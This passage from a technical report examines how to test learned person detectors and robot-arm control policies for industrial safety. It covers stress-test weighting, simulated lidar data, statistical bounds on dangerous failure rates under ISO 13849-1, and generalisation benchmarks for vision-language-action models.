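A stress test with equal numbers of visits in the four conditions would have a miss rate of 11.5%, about 80 times the true rate of 0.14%. A representative test of 2,000 visits would probably come close to the true rate, but it would include only about three misses and two people in suits, too few for a tester to learn that suits are so dangerous. The remedy is again to weight the stress test's miss rate for each condition by that condition's share of visits in practice.

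For this to work, the testers have to choose the stress examples by condition, not by whether the detector failed. Searching for images on which a detector fails, as Kurzidem and colleagues did, is a good way to discover that crouching is a problem. But if the crouching workers in the test set were chosen because a detector missed them, the test will overstate the miss rate for crouching workers in general. Once the developers know about the condition, they need new recordings of it. They also need long representative recordings to find conditions that nobody thought to stage.

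The shares have to come from observing real workplaces. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) installed a camera unit in a working robot cell at each of two companies. They tracked where people stood over several shifts and separated those working at the cell from those passing by. In both cells, people spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture, but the passing traffic differed noticeably even though the cells were similar in size and equipment. A developer should therefore be wary of applying the shares from one cell to another.

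The study aimed to propose better-sized protective zones rather than build a test set, but similar recordings could show how often workers crouch or carry large boxes. However, Bajrami and colleagues used a publicly available pose-estimation model, without retraining it, to find people in the images. Such a model may well miss some of the same crouching and half-hidden workers as the detector under test, and the sample would then include too few of them.

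The laser scanners that already guard such cells offer a way to avoid this problem. If the camera unit saved its images whenever the scanner registered an object, and people labelled them afterwards, the choice of images would not depend on any learned model. Each time the scanner reacted to a person the camera system had missed, the developers would have a real example of a failure without anyone being at risk. They would still need some randomly timed recordings, since a scanner covers only the area close to the robot.

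Getting permission may be harder than the technical work. Bajrami and colleagues could recruit only two companies. Firms worried about data protection, and those two were reluctant to change an approved safety concept because any change requires a new risk assessment. Non-disclosure agreements also prevented the researchers from publishing all their data.

Much of the public data is staged. *LiHRA* (Plahl, Katranis and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,431 laser scans of a person near a robot arm, or about seven minutes of recording. They cover six acted scenes, three of which end in a collision. Staging is the only acceptable way to collect collisions deliberately, and researchers can tell an actor to look distracted. But the scans can't be used to estimate how often real workers are distracted.

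### Training on simulated laser scans

Developers can also create rare situations in a simulator. *GDPR-Compliant Person Recognition in Industrial Environments Using MEMS-LiDAR and Hybrid Data* (Basile, Sprute and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps when the real training data come from the wrong place. The system detects unauthorised people in industrial areas with a lidar, a laser scanner that records a scene as a three-dimensional cloud of points. The points don't show faces, which makes it easier to comply with European privacy law.

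The researchers recorded 2,100 real scans outdoors at their institute in Lemgo, Germany. They generated another 2,100 in CARLA, a driving simulator, with groups of three to ten people at three pedestrian crossings and on a path. They trained four copies of the same network, each on 2,100 scans with a different mix of real and simulated data, and tested them on about 230 scans from a factory.

| Training data | Average precision in the factory |
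|---|---|
| Real outdoor scans only | 0.10 |
| Simulated scans only | 0.27 |
| Half real, half simulated | 0.54 |
| 30% real, 70% simulated | 0.45 |

Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a model finds more of the people and draws fewer boxes in the wrong place. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the space the two boxes cover together. A low score can come from badly placed boxes as well as from missed people, and a misplaced box might still be enough to stop a robot. In one example with six people, the model trained on real scans found two, the model trained on simulated scans found none, and the model trained on an equal mixture found four. Overall, though, the model trained on simulated scans had higher average precision than the one trained on real scans.

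One possible reason for the poor result with real data is that the scanner's viewpoint differed. The scanner was 4 m above the ground and tilted by 16° outdoors, but 5 m up and tilted by 23° in the factory. Basile and colleagues corrected the outdoor coordinates for height and tilt, but such a correction cannot add points on surfaces the laser never reached. From a higher and steeper position, the laser reaches more of people's heads and shoulders, and the gaps behind them fall in different places.

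The researchers thought the variety of the scenes mattered more. All the real scans came from a single viewpoint and included few crowds or close interactions, while the simulated ones had many people who partly hid one another. This explanation is plausible, because the simulator showed only public streets and paths and so can't have helped by resembling the factory. The real scans must also have contributed, since the equal mixture scored twice as high as simulation alone. The network may have learned from them what this scanner's points look like, while the simulated scans supplied the variety.

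The experiment can't separate the effect of viewpoint from that of variety, because the two sets of training data differed in both. Training on real scans of crowds from several positions would test the explanation better. The researchers also report no comparable score on outdoor scenes, so it is unclear how much of the poor result comes from the move into the factory and how much from a model that was already weak.

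The test set is also small. Its 230 scans all come from one scanner position at one factory entrance, so many of them may show the same people moments apart. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.10 and 0.54, but it might explain the gap between 0.54 and 0.45, so the study is weak evidence that an equal mixture is best.

Basile and colleagues consider 0.54 too low for industrial use. They left factory scans out of the training data to isolate the effect of simulation, and they expect that adding some would help considerably. Their results support using simulation to make training data more complete but, as with artificial skin images, not to replace real test data.

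### Injuries and what the records contain

No public source appears to have traced an injury from an industrial robot to unrepresentative data. The closest case is a death at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea in November 2023, when a robot crushed a man who was inspecting it. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* reported that the machine had failed to distinguish him from a box of vegetables. But according to NBC Washington, the police said that the robot was a simple machine for moving boxes, without advanced AI, and that it had not confused a human with a box. The man had apparently walked up to it carrying a box, which probably triggered its sensors.

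The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such injuries don't happen, because learned person detection is still new in factories and other safeguards often work alongside it. For example, New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* quotes the maker of the ADAR One describing it as a safety layer beneath any camera or AI. With such a layer, a person the detector misses is injured only if the other safeguard also fails.

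Injury records also contain too little detail. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, the largest collection of its kind, each described in one to three sentences. In 55% of the claims the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% whether it was switched on. The collection is also incomplete, because most very large employers insure themselves and some injured workers never file a claim.

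In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022, and called for more structured and detailed descriptions. The United States also lacks a standard classification for robot injuries. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* explains that investigators in Washington State look for these injuries by searching injury records for keywords.

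An investigator would need the images from the seconds before an accident, the detector's output, the software version and a description of the training and test sets to blame the data for it. Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number. That would help with mechanical faults, but it may not identify the detector, which may come from a different company and change with each software update. Injury claims also omit cases in which a camera system misses a worker but a light barrier stops the arm before anyone is hurt.

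## Bounding a robot's rate of dangerous failures from test data

Before anyone gets hurt, a developer needs to know how often a safeguard fails, so injury records are of little use. Machine-safety standards measure this as the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHd). A dangerous failure is one that leaves people unprotected, such as an arm that keeps moving when it should stop. Failures that only halt production are excluded. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the standard for machine controls now calls PFHd an average frequency. The new name is more accurate because PFHd is a rate.

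The standard, from ISO (2023), grades each safety function by one of five performance levels. IFA (2017), the insurers' research institute, lists the range of PFHd for each:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 333,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 to 1 million hours |
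| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

The required level depends on the safety function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 robot standards set level d as the default for a protective stop, which halts the arm when a safeguard detects someone. A designer can choose another level but must justify it with a more comprehensive risk assessment.

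Engineers usually calculate PFHd from the lifetimes of parts such as relays and from how well the control system detects its own faults. A 2026 technical report from ISO does this with Markov models, which represent how a system moves between working and failed states. But a camera system can miss a person even when all its hardware is working, and component lifetimes don't account for such errors. DGUV points out that the 2023 standard has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. A developer therefore has to estimate the rate of these errors from test data.

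### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true chance of failure per trial is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. If each trial is an hour of operation, a bound of one failure in a million hours requires about three million hours without a failure. That would take one robot 342 years of continuous operation, or 100 robots about three and a half years. If one dangerous failure occurs during testing, the same bound requires about 4.7 million hours in total.

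The developer also can't change the model during the test, because a new version may fail on different inputs. Even a system that is good enough could easily not pass. If its true failure rate were half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of running for three million hours without a failure.

The test hours also have to resemble those at the site where the robot will work. A robot in an empty hall can run for years without failing to detect a person. All those hours would count towards the three million, but the resulting bound would apply only to similarly empty sites.

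### A sphere around each joint

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the long wait by combining recorded human movements with a simulation. The system finds 13 of a person's joints in camera images. It uses two seconds of movement to predict each joint's position at ten moments over the next 0.4 seconds, and it estimates how uncertain each predicted position is.

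A separate program, SARA shield, uses the predictions to determine whether the robot may move. It calculates the space that the person's body could occupy and the space that the arm will pass through. If the two overlap, the arm has to stop. The program therefore needs a region that almost certainly contains each joint, and the researchers use a sphere around the joint's predicted position.

They set the size of the spheres by conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's past errors into a region with a stated chance of containing the truth. It needs calibration data that the developers did not use for training. For every calibration example, they calculate a score:

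score = distance between predicted and true position / σ

Here σ is the model's estimate of its uncertainty in the direction where that uncertainty is largest. The researchers then find the threshold α that 99.99% of the scores do not exceed, and give each new prediction a sphere of radius α · σ. If α were 6 and σ were 3 cm, the radius would be 18 cm. They calculate a separate α for each joint at each of the ten moments.

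The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If a new score is equally likely to hold any place in a ranking with 9,999 calibration scores, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the largest. A sphere based on the largest calibration score therefore contains the joint with a probability of 99.99%. The guarantee holds even if the model's predictions are poor, because poor predictions lead to larger spheres.

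The method requires the calibration and new data to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Random draws from the same source meet this condition, but the movements of a worker who is faster or less predictable than the people in the calibration data do not. Exchangeability is a strict form of the requirement that data match the deployment distribution. Even when it holds, the 99.99% is an average over all movements, so the spheres could fail much more often when a worker crouches.

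In the study's results, the spheres missed 0.016% of joint positions on a person the system had not seen before, although they should have missed at most 0.01%. In an earlier version of the study, spheres calibrated to contain 99% of positions contained only 98.25%, which Thumm and colleagues attributed to faster movements in the test data than in the calibration data.

### From a wrong prediction to a collision

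A joint outside its sphere seldom leads to an accident. The robot may be on the other side of the person, or the joint may be only slightly outside. The researchers therefore distinguish two events. A prediction failure, F, occurs if any of the 13 joints is outside its sphere at any of the ten moments. A dangerous failure, D, occurs if the robot touches the person during a movement that the program had approved as safe. Since correct spheres would have ruled out contact, D can happen only if F does, and

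PFHd = N · P(F) · P(D | F)

N is the number of safety checks per hour, which is 900,000 because the program makes one every 4 milliseconds. P(F) is the chance that a prediction fails, and P(D | F) is the chance that a failed prediction leads to a dangerous contact.

To estimate P(F), the researchers count failures in recorded movements. Each prediction uses a window of 50 frames, and the next window contains 49 of the same frames, so counting every window as an independent trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence. They reduce the number of windows to an effective sample size:

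N_eff = number of windows / (2L), where L = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

ρ₁ is the correlation between failures in neighbouring windows, ρ₂ the correlation between failures two windows apart, and so on. The extra factor of 2 is there because the dataset contains each recording twice, in versions offset by one frame. The number of failures shrinks in the same proportion.

The correction raises the upper limit considerably. The study recorded 436 failures. Suppose, for illustration, that they occurred in 100,000 windows and that L is 25. The corrected sample would then have 2,000 windows and about nine failures. The observed rate would still be 0.44%, but the upper limit, at the confidence used in the study, would rise from 0.54% to about 1.5%.

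Both probabilities then get a Clopper-Pearson upper limit. This is the highest probability at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would still have a chance of ε:

upper limit = B⁻¹(1 − ε; k + 1, n − k)

Here k is the number of failures in n trials, and B⁻¹ is a quantile of the beta distribution, which statistical software can calculate. With no failures and ε = 5%, the formula gives the simple rule's limit of 3/n. The researchers wanted 99.999% confidence in the final result, so they calculated each limit at about 99.9995% confidence.

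For P(D | F), they replayed the failed predictions in a simulation. They put the person at random positions and orientations around a robot arm, at random points in a recorded pick-and-place task. In 265 billion placements, there were four dangerous failures. That is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the upper limit at this confidence is about five times higher, at 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. The upper limit for P(F) was 1.3%. Multiplying gives

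900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour

This is just inside the range for level d. A direct test with four failures would have had to run for about 22 million hours, or about 2,500 years, to establish the same bound at the same confidence.

Thumm and colleagues also tested three other ways of choosing the spheres. The first does not use the movement predictions. Instead, a sphere around the last known position grows at 2 m/s, the speed limit in ISO's rules for positioning safeguards. The second uses one high threshold for all joints and points in time. The third uses the model's uncertainty without conformal prediction and assumes that its errors follow a normal distribution.

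| Method | Median sphere | Largest 5% of spheres | Dangerous failures in simulation | Bound per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth at 2 m/s | 0.69 m³ | over 3.2 m³ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One high threshold | 0.41 m³ | over 6.4 m³ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Separate thresholds (main method) | 0.09 m³ | over 0.65 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| No conformal prediction | 0.01 m³ | over 0.17 m³ | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

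Without conformal prediction, the bound is one dangerous failure in about 60 hours, so the technique is clearly worth using. The main method's median sphere has a radius of about 28 cm, compared with 55 cm for the 2 m/s rule, so the robot can keep working with people closer to it. But the main method's bound is almost six times higher than the rule's, and only 5% below the limit for level d.

### One test subject and no fast movements

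The recorded movements come from Human3.6M, a dataset of people acting out everyday activities in a laboratory. The researchers trained the system on five people, used a sixth for validation and calibration, and tested it on a seventh. The correction for overlapping windows accounts for the similarity between one moment and the next, but every test window still shows the same person.

With n = 1, the simple rule's formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives 95%, so a good result from one person is compatible with the system working badly for up to 95% of people. To be 95% confident that the system works badly for fewer than 5%, a developer would need to test it on 59 randomly chosen people and get a good result for all of them.

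The simulation's confidence level has a similar limitation. The 265 billion placements reuse the same 436 failed predictions, about 600 million times each. More placements make the estimate for those failures more precise, but they don't test what happens if another person's joints end up further outside the spheres. This matters because the low final figure depends almost entirely on the simulation. An upper limit of 1.3% allows 11,700 failed predictions an hour, and the estimate that these cause less than one dangerous failure in a million hours comes from the simulation.

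The researchers also removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 m/s, because ISO's rules assume that nobody exceeds this speed and including the data would have made the comparison with those rules unfair. But people do exceed it when they stumble or snatch a hand away, and such movements may be especially dangerous near a robot. If a worker made one in the robot's path every 1,000 hours, and one in 100 of these led to a contact that the system had not foreseen, these contacts would add 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, about ten times the entire bound.

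The bound also applies to a system with two cameras watching one person. The tests on a real robot arm used a single depth camera. In every test, the arm stopped before the operator could reach it, but even 1,000 such successes would show only that the arm fails to stop in time in fewer than 0.3% of approaches.

Thumm and colleagues present the result as a bound under their simulated test distribution, and they plan to repeat the evaluation on a larger and more varied set of movements. They also call a bounded PFHd necessary but not sufficient for a performance level. ISO 13849-1 also has requirements for the control system's structure, fault detection, and protection against software errors and single causes that disable several parts at once. Their system has a single channel with no backup hardware, so it can't meet Category 3, which requires a control system to keep working after any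 single fault.

The robot standards used to require Category 3 along with level d. Two KEBA safety specialists said in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) that a draft of the revision would allow a design without redundancy if its PFHd was below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. The published standard may use a different figure. The main method's bound is more than twice the draft figure, whereas the bounds for the 2 m/s rule and the single high threshold are well below it.

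### Seven more seconds in the robot's path

In the simulation, a person is always within 10 metres of the robot and is in its path for 2.3 minutes per hour of operation. The researchers chose these conditions as typical of people working with robots. The bound depends on these conditions because a failed prediction can't cause a collision when the person is out of reach.

If risk grows in proportion to exposure, about 5% more exposure is enough to break the limit of one in a million. That is 2.42 minutes per hour instead of 2.3, or seven more seconds. This is this report's own calculation, as are the other figures in the table:

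| Time in the robot's path, per hour | Bound per hour | Range of performance level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| 2.3 minutes (as simulated) | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| 5 minutes | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
| 10 minutes | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | b |
| 60 minutes | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | a |

Risk is only approximately proportional to exposure. A worker who spends longer in the robot's path may also stand closer to it or make different movements, in which case risk would grow faster or more slowly than exposure.

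It is also debatable whether exposure belongs in PFHd at all, because the standard already accounts for it when a designer works out the required level with its risk graph, a decision tree based on the severity of injury, the exposure and the chance of avoiding harm. According to IFA, exposure counts as high if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there. For a serious injury that a worker could hardly avoid, the required level is d if exposure is low and e if it is high. A designer who used low exposure to justify level d, and then again to reduce the calculated PFHd, would be counting it twice.

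But the usual definition is hard to apply to a person detector. A worn-out relay is faulty even when no one is nearby, whereas the system can mispredict a person's movements only when someone is there. One solution would be to calculate the bound as if someone were always in the robot's path and use the risk graph to account for exposure. By the same proportional calculation, the main method would drop to level a, while the single high threshold would have a bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, still within the range for level d. The high threshold would be a better choice where exposure is uncertain, if the factory can accept more frequent stops.

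### Tigers and shuffled movements

The guarantee fails when the data aren't exchangeable, so the system also has detectors for out-of-distribution inputs. One checks the image from the first camera, and another checks the sequence of joint positions. Each scores an input by how much the network's answer depends on parameters that the training data did little to determine. The researchers set the thresholds so that each detector would flag about 10% of ordinary inputs.

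The image detector distinguished ordinary images from images in a tiger dataset with an AUC of 0.998. The movement detector distinguished real sequences from sequences with shuffled frames with an AUC of 0.986. These scores are excellent, but the tests were easy. Unusual inputs in a factory are more likely to show workers in fire-protection suits or half hidden behind boxes, and these resemble the training images much more closely than pictures of tigers do. The scores don't show whether the detectors would flag such inputs as unusual.

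On the Human3.6M test data, filtering out the flagged inputs removed 2 of the 436 prediction failures. The bound rose slightly, from 9.48 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.50 × 10⁻⁷, which suggests that the flagged inputs were no more likely to lead to a failure than the rest. Thumm and colleagues say that the filter had no impact here but could be crucial in other settings. That is possible, since the test subject was in the same laboratory as the people in the training data, so the detectors had little to find. Still, the other 434 failures came from inputs that the detectors accepted as normal. Such a detector may catch a broken camera or a strange scene, but it can't make up for training and calibration data that cover too few people.

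If the robot needed 50 clean frames in a row before every prediction, a single flagged frame would leave it without a new prediction for two seconds. The researchers therefore replace a flagged pose with the one the system predicted for that moment, and require only the last three frames to be clean. This increased the share of time steps with a valid new prediction from 68.7% to 74.7% and raised the average error by only 1.9%. But the researchers acknowledge that the conformal guarantee does not cover reused predictions, even though the system depends on them when its input is most doubtful.

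The detectors are also slow, taking about 45 of the 66 milliseconds the system typically needs for a prediction on a powerful computer. At 25 frames a second, a new image arrives every 40 milliseconds. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 13 cm in 66 milliseconds. The researchers leave timing guarantees to future work.

### Measuring exposure instead of assuming it

Thumm and colleagues say that the simulated positions should match the real situation, and a factory could supply the data for this. Bajrami and colleagues used the recorded paths of people in their two robot cells to count how often protective zones of different sizes would have stopped the robot. Based on this comparison, they proposed reducing the safety distance in one cell from 1.74 m to 1.44 m.

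The same kind of replay could replace the random placements. The simulation would place a failed prediction at a position taken from the recordings instead of a random one within 10 metres. It should also use the robot's actual position at that moment, because people don't approach at random times. If workers step in mainly to load parts while the arm is waiting, the risk may be much lower than you would estimate from the time they spend near it, but it may be higher if they reach in to free a jammed part while the arm is moving.

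The bound would also have to include the uncertainty in measured exposure. Suppose that workers spend an average of 2.3 minutes per hour in the robot's path over ten recorded shifts, with a standard deviation of one minute between shifts. The 95% upper limit for the long-run average is 2.9 minutes, which raises the bound to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and puts it outside level d. With this much variation, it would take more than 180 shifts to bring the upper limit down to 2.42 minutes. A designer would do better to choose larger spheres than to record for months to confirm a 5% margin.

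Errors in the recordings would also matter more than in the original study. Bajrami and colleagues used their results only to advise a safety engineer, so a person missed by the camera could make the advice worse but not the cell less safe. In a calculation of PFHd, every missed person lowers the apparent exposure and makes the bound lower than it should be. An independent sensor, such as the cell's laser scanner, could show how many people the camera had missed.

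The recordings came from cells where a laser scanner already slows or stops the robot when someone comes close. Workers there have a reason to keep their distance, because every stop delays their work. A system with smaller protective zones would give them less reason to stay away, so exposure could rise after installation. These recordings can therefore support only a provisional bound, and the factory would have to measure exposure again once workers are used to the new system.

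## Robot arms with learned control in unfamiliar settings

A person detector determines when a robot arm has to stop. In newer robots, a learned system also controls how the arm moves. Conventional industrial arms repeat a path an engineer has programmed, which works well as long as every part arrives in the same place. Developers hope arms that learn from examples will cope with new objects, tables and rooms.

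People teach an arm a task by performing it many times, either by steering the arm or by using a hand-held gripper with a camera. Each recording, or demonstration, pairs the images at every moment with the person's next movement. Developers then train a network, known as a policy, to predict the movement from the images. Vision-language-action models, the most general policies, also receive a written instruction. The arm carries out the predicted movement, the cameras take new images, and the policy predicts again.

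A small error can leave the arm in a position that none of the demonstrations include, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Part of the deployment distribution therefore depends on the system itself, as with a chatbot. The rest depends on the site: the objects and their layout, the camera position, the lighting, the background, the wording of instructions and the arm's starting pose.

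### A test that repeated the training scenes

Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a 2023 set of simulated household tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Many models succeed in more than 95% of attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-PRO* why such scores reveal little about performance in new settings. Each test task has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see, so a policy can pass by replaying a memorised movement. Randomly splitting one hospital's X-rays into training and test sets has the same weakness.

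The researchers found several signs of memorisation. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm grasped the air where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the movement. Two models, OpenVLA and π0, failed completely when an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. A newer model, π0.5, trained on more varied data, still succeeded in some trials at distances up to about 0.4 units.

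### Changing one factor at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on LIBERO tasks, changing one factor at a time. The table gives the drop in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over all ten models and for two that had scored above 90%.

| What changed | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT (97.1% before) | π0 (94.2% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 62 | 37 | 78 |
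| Arm's starting pose | 60 | 60 | 88 |
| Image noise | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| Object layout | 30 | 20 | 24 |
| Lighting | 30 | 11 | 15 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 16 | 33 |
| Background | 23 | 5 | 16 |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are large. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, or by 15° to 75° around the scene. The size of each drop depends on how large a change they chose, so the table doesn't prove that camera position matters more than lighting in a real factory. In a factory with windows, the sunlight changes every day, but a bolted-down camera may never move by 15°.

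A second camera on the arm's wrist made OpenVLA-OFT much less sensitive to movement of the main camera. The standard version, which has the wrist camera, lost 37 points when the main camera moved, while a version without it lost 79. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its view of the object stays much the same wherever the main camera is.

The small drop for reworded instructions is misleading. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, it tended to fetch the original object, and its success rate fell almost to zero. The scene alone had been enough to identify the task in training, so the model had learned to rely on the scene instead of the instruction. A policy can therefore seem robust to changes in an input because it ignores that input.

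Real sites usually differ from the training setting in several ways at once. When Fei and colleagues combined two changes, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than expected if the two effects were independent, so tests that change one factor at a time probably overestimate how well a model will perform at a new site.

The researchers also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied simulated scenes. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with a moved camera, but only from 22% to 30% with a changed starting pose. The new demonstrations came from the same software as the test, so part of the gain may reflect a closer match with this benchmark.

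### Newer models

Models have improved since then, but the original test still does not show large differences that exist between them. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six newer models on LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus and a separate set of reworded instructions. The table gives their success rates.

| Model | Original test | Camera moved | Starting pose changed | Instruction reworded |
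|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 71.3% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 57.0% | 68.4% | 82.2% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 40.2% | 55.6% | 75.7% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 74.3% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 44.7% | 72.0% | 51.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 72.7% | 52.6% | 70.5% |

On the same benchmark, π0 succeeded in only 14% of tasks with a moved camera and 6% with a changed starting pose, so π0.5 is a large improvement over π0. Lighting is much less of a problem, with an average success rate of 95% across the six models. But the model with the best original score did worst with a moved camera, so a buyer who chose by the original score could easily pick the wrong model.

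The best overall result on LIBERO-Plus comes from *ΔWAM* (2026), which reports a model that succeeds in 87.8% of the altered tasks and 98.2% of the original ones, although moved cameras and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested another current model without extra training, and its success rate fell from 96.8% to 80.0%.

These benchmarks set up the scene before the arm starts to move. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, changed it during the task, for example by moving the target as the arm approached. They ran each of 8,000 cases with and without the change, with identical movements up to that moment, so any systematic difference in success must come from the change. Success rates fell for all fourteen models, by 11 to 26 percentage points. The model with the highest success rate after the change still failed in 21% of the cases it solved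 without the change. Updating the models' view of the scene more often did not eliminate the drop. If people in a factory put down parts while the arm is working, the arm needs this kind of test as well.

### More places or more demonstrations

All those results come from simulation. Lin and colleagues used real arms to study what kind of data helps in new places (*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, 2024). They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials.

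The researchers concentrated on two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. In the main experiment, they recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each. They trained policies on random subsets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 places, using between one in 32 and all of the demonstrations from each place. They then tested each policy in eight new places with new objects. Testers gave points for each step of the task, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 1. To limit the testers' bias, the researchers ran the policies in random order and used the same starting positions for each.

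The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

1 − score = β · X^α

X is the number of training places, objects or place-object pairs, and β and α are constants fitted to the results, with α below zero. The researchers calculated that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would need 1,191 place-object pairs. A policy trained on 32 pairs scored 0.933, which implies that α is roughly −0.5, so halving the shortfall would take about four times as many pairs.

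Additional demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 place-object pairs, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. Extra objects in each place didn't help much either once there were enough places. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which introduces a collection of videos of skilled work, reports that the study's score for pouring water rose from 0.14 with one training place to 0.74 with sixteen. Using four objects instead of one in each of the sixteen places gave a score of 0.73.

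This is a strong reason for a developer with a fixed budget to keep moving to new places. Suppose a demonstration takes one minute and setting up in a new place takes an hour. In 3,520 minutes, a team could record 380 demonstrations in each of eight places, or 50 in each of 32. The second plan produces only 1,600 demonstrations, compared with 3,040 for the first, but by the fitted relation its shortfall would be about half as large.

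Lin and colleagues tested this advice on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new places. This is impressive for so little work, but there were only eight test places. For pouring water, the average success rate was 85%, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between places, so the average over all such places could plausibly be as low as 70%. The power law is also based on only six points per curve, and the team did not collect the 1,191 pairs needed to check the prediction. In *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), a similar study of the number of training objects, curves that flatten out fitted the results best, so the last few percentage points of reliability may require even more training data than a power law suggests.

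The results also depended on an image network already trained on a large collection of other pictures, so thirty-two places are enough only for a policy that starts with such a network. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

### Evidence from other datasets

Later work mostly supports collecting data from many places. *HubEgo-100K* describes a 2025 study of π0.5 that kept the number of training samples fixed but drew them from between 3 and 104 locations. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally rose with the number of locations, and with 104 it approached that of a model trained in the test homes. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), spreading 1,000 cup-stacking demonstrations over more simulated scenes, from 10 up to 1,000, steadily improved success in unseen scenes. *EgoVerse* (2026) found the same pattern in videos of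 people at work, though it measured how well a model predicted movements rather than whether a robot succeeded.

Training data should vary in the same ways as the conditions the robot will face. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes policies given extra training with one object in up to 16 scenes. They improved by more than 30 percentage points in new scenes, but most did worse than before with new objects. A factory that changes its products every month but never moves its robots should therefore spend more on varying the objects in its training data than on varying the scenes.

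*MolmoB0T* (2026) is a partial exception. Its policies learned to pick up objects entirely from simulated demonstrations. Their performance on a real arm improved with more demonstrations but not with more types of object. The researchers suggest that the model's pretrained vision and language network could already recognise new objects. They ran these real trials in a single workroom, so the trials could not have shown much benefit from training in a wider range of rooms.

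Testing also requires many trials. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran 2,331 real-world trials to cover three tasks, varying only the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. They note that most studies run fewer than 15 trials per task. Even 14 successes in 14 trials are compatible with a failure rate of 19%. They typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100 by using a statistical model to choose the most informative combination of factors for each trial. Their method identifies the conditions under which a policy fails, but it doesn't estimate how often the policy would fail at a particular site.

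### Industrial readiness

In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) checked published descriptions of 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use, on subjects such as adaptability, safety, speed and cost. The highest-rated model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of the criteria, or 12%. About 31% of the models met the criterion for generalising to different environments, but only 3.4% met any of the safety criteria.

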